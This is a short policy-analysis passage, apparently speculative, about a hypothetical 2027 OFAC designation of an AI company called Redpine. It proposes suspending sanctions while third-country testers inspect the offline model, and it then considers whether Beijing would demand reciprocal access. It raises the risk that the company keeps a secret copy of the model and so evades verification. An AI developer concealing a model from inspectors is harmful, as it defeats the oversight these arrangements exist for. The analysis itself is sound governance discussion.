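For a designation in March 2027, OFAC would need a cruder arrangement. It could suspend the block for three months at a time while Redpine kept the model offline and let testers from a country acceptable to both governments examine it. If Redpine broke the deal, OFAC would restore the block, much as the US could reimpose its suspended export ban on ZTE. This would give Redpine a continuing reason not to use a secret copy of the model, though it would not prove that none existed.

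Beijing would probably ask for the same access to American models in return for letting the testers in. A Fudan University commentary on Anthropic's proposal for a pause makes the similar point that laboratories in both countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Washington has never asked an American AI company to admit Chinese inspectors.
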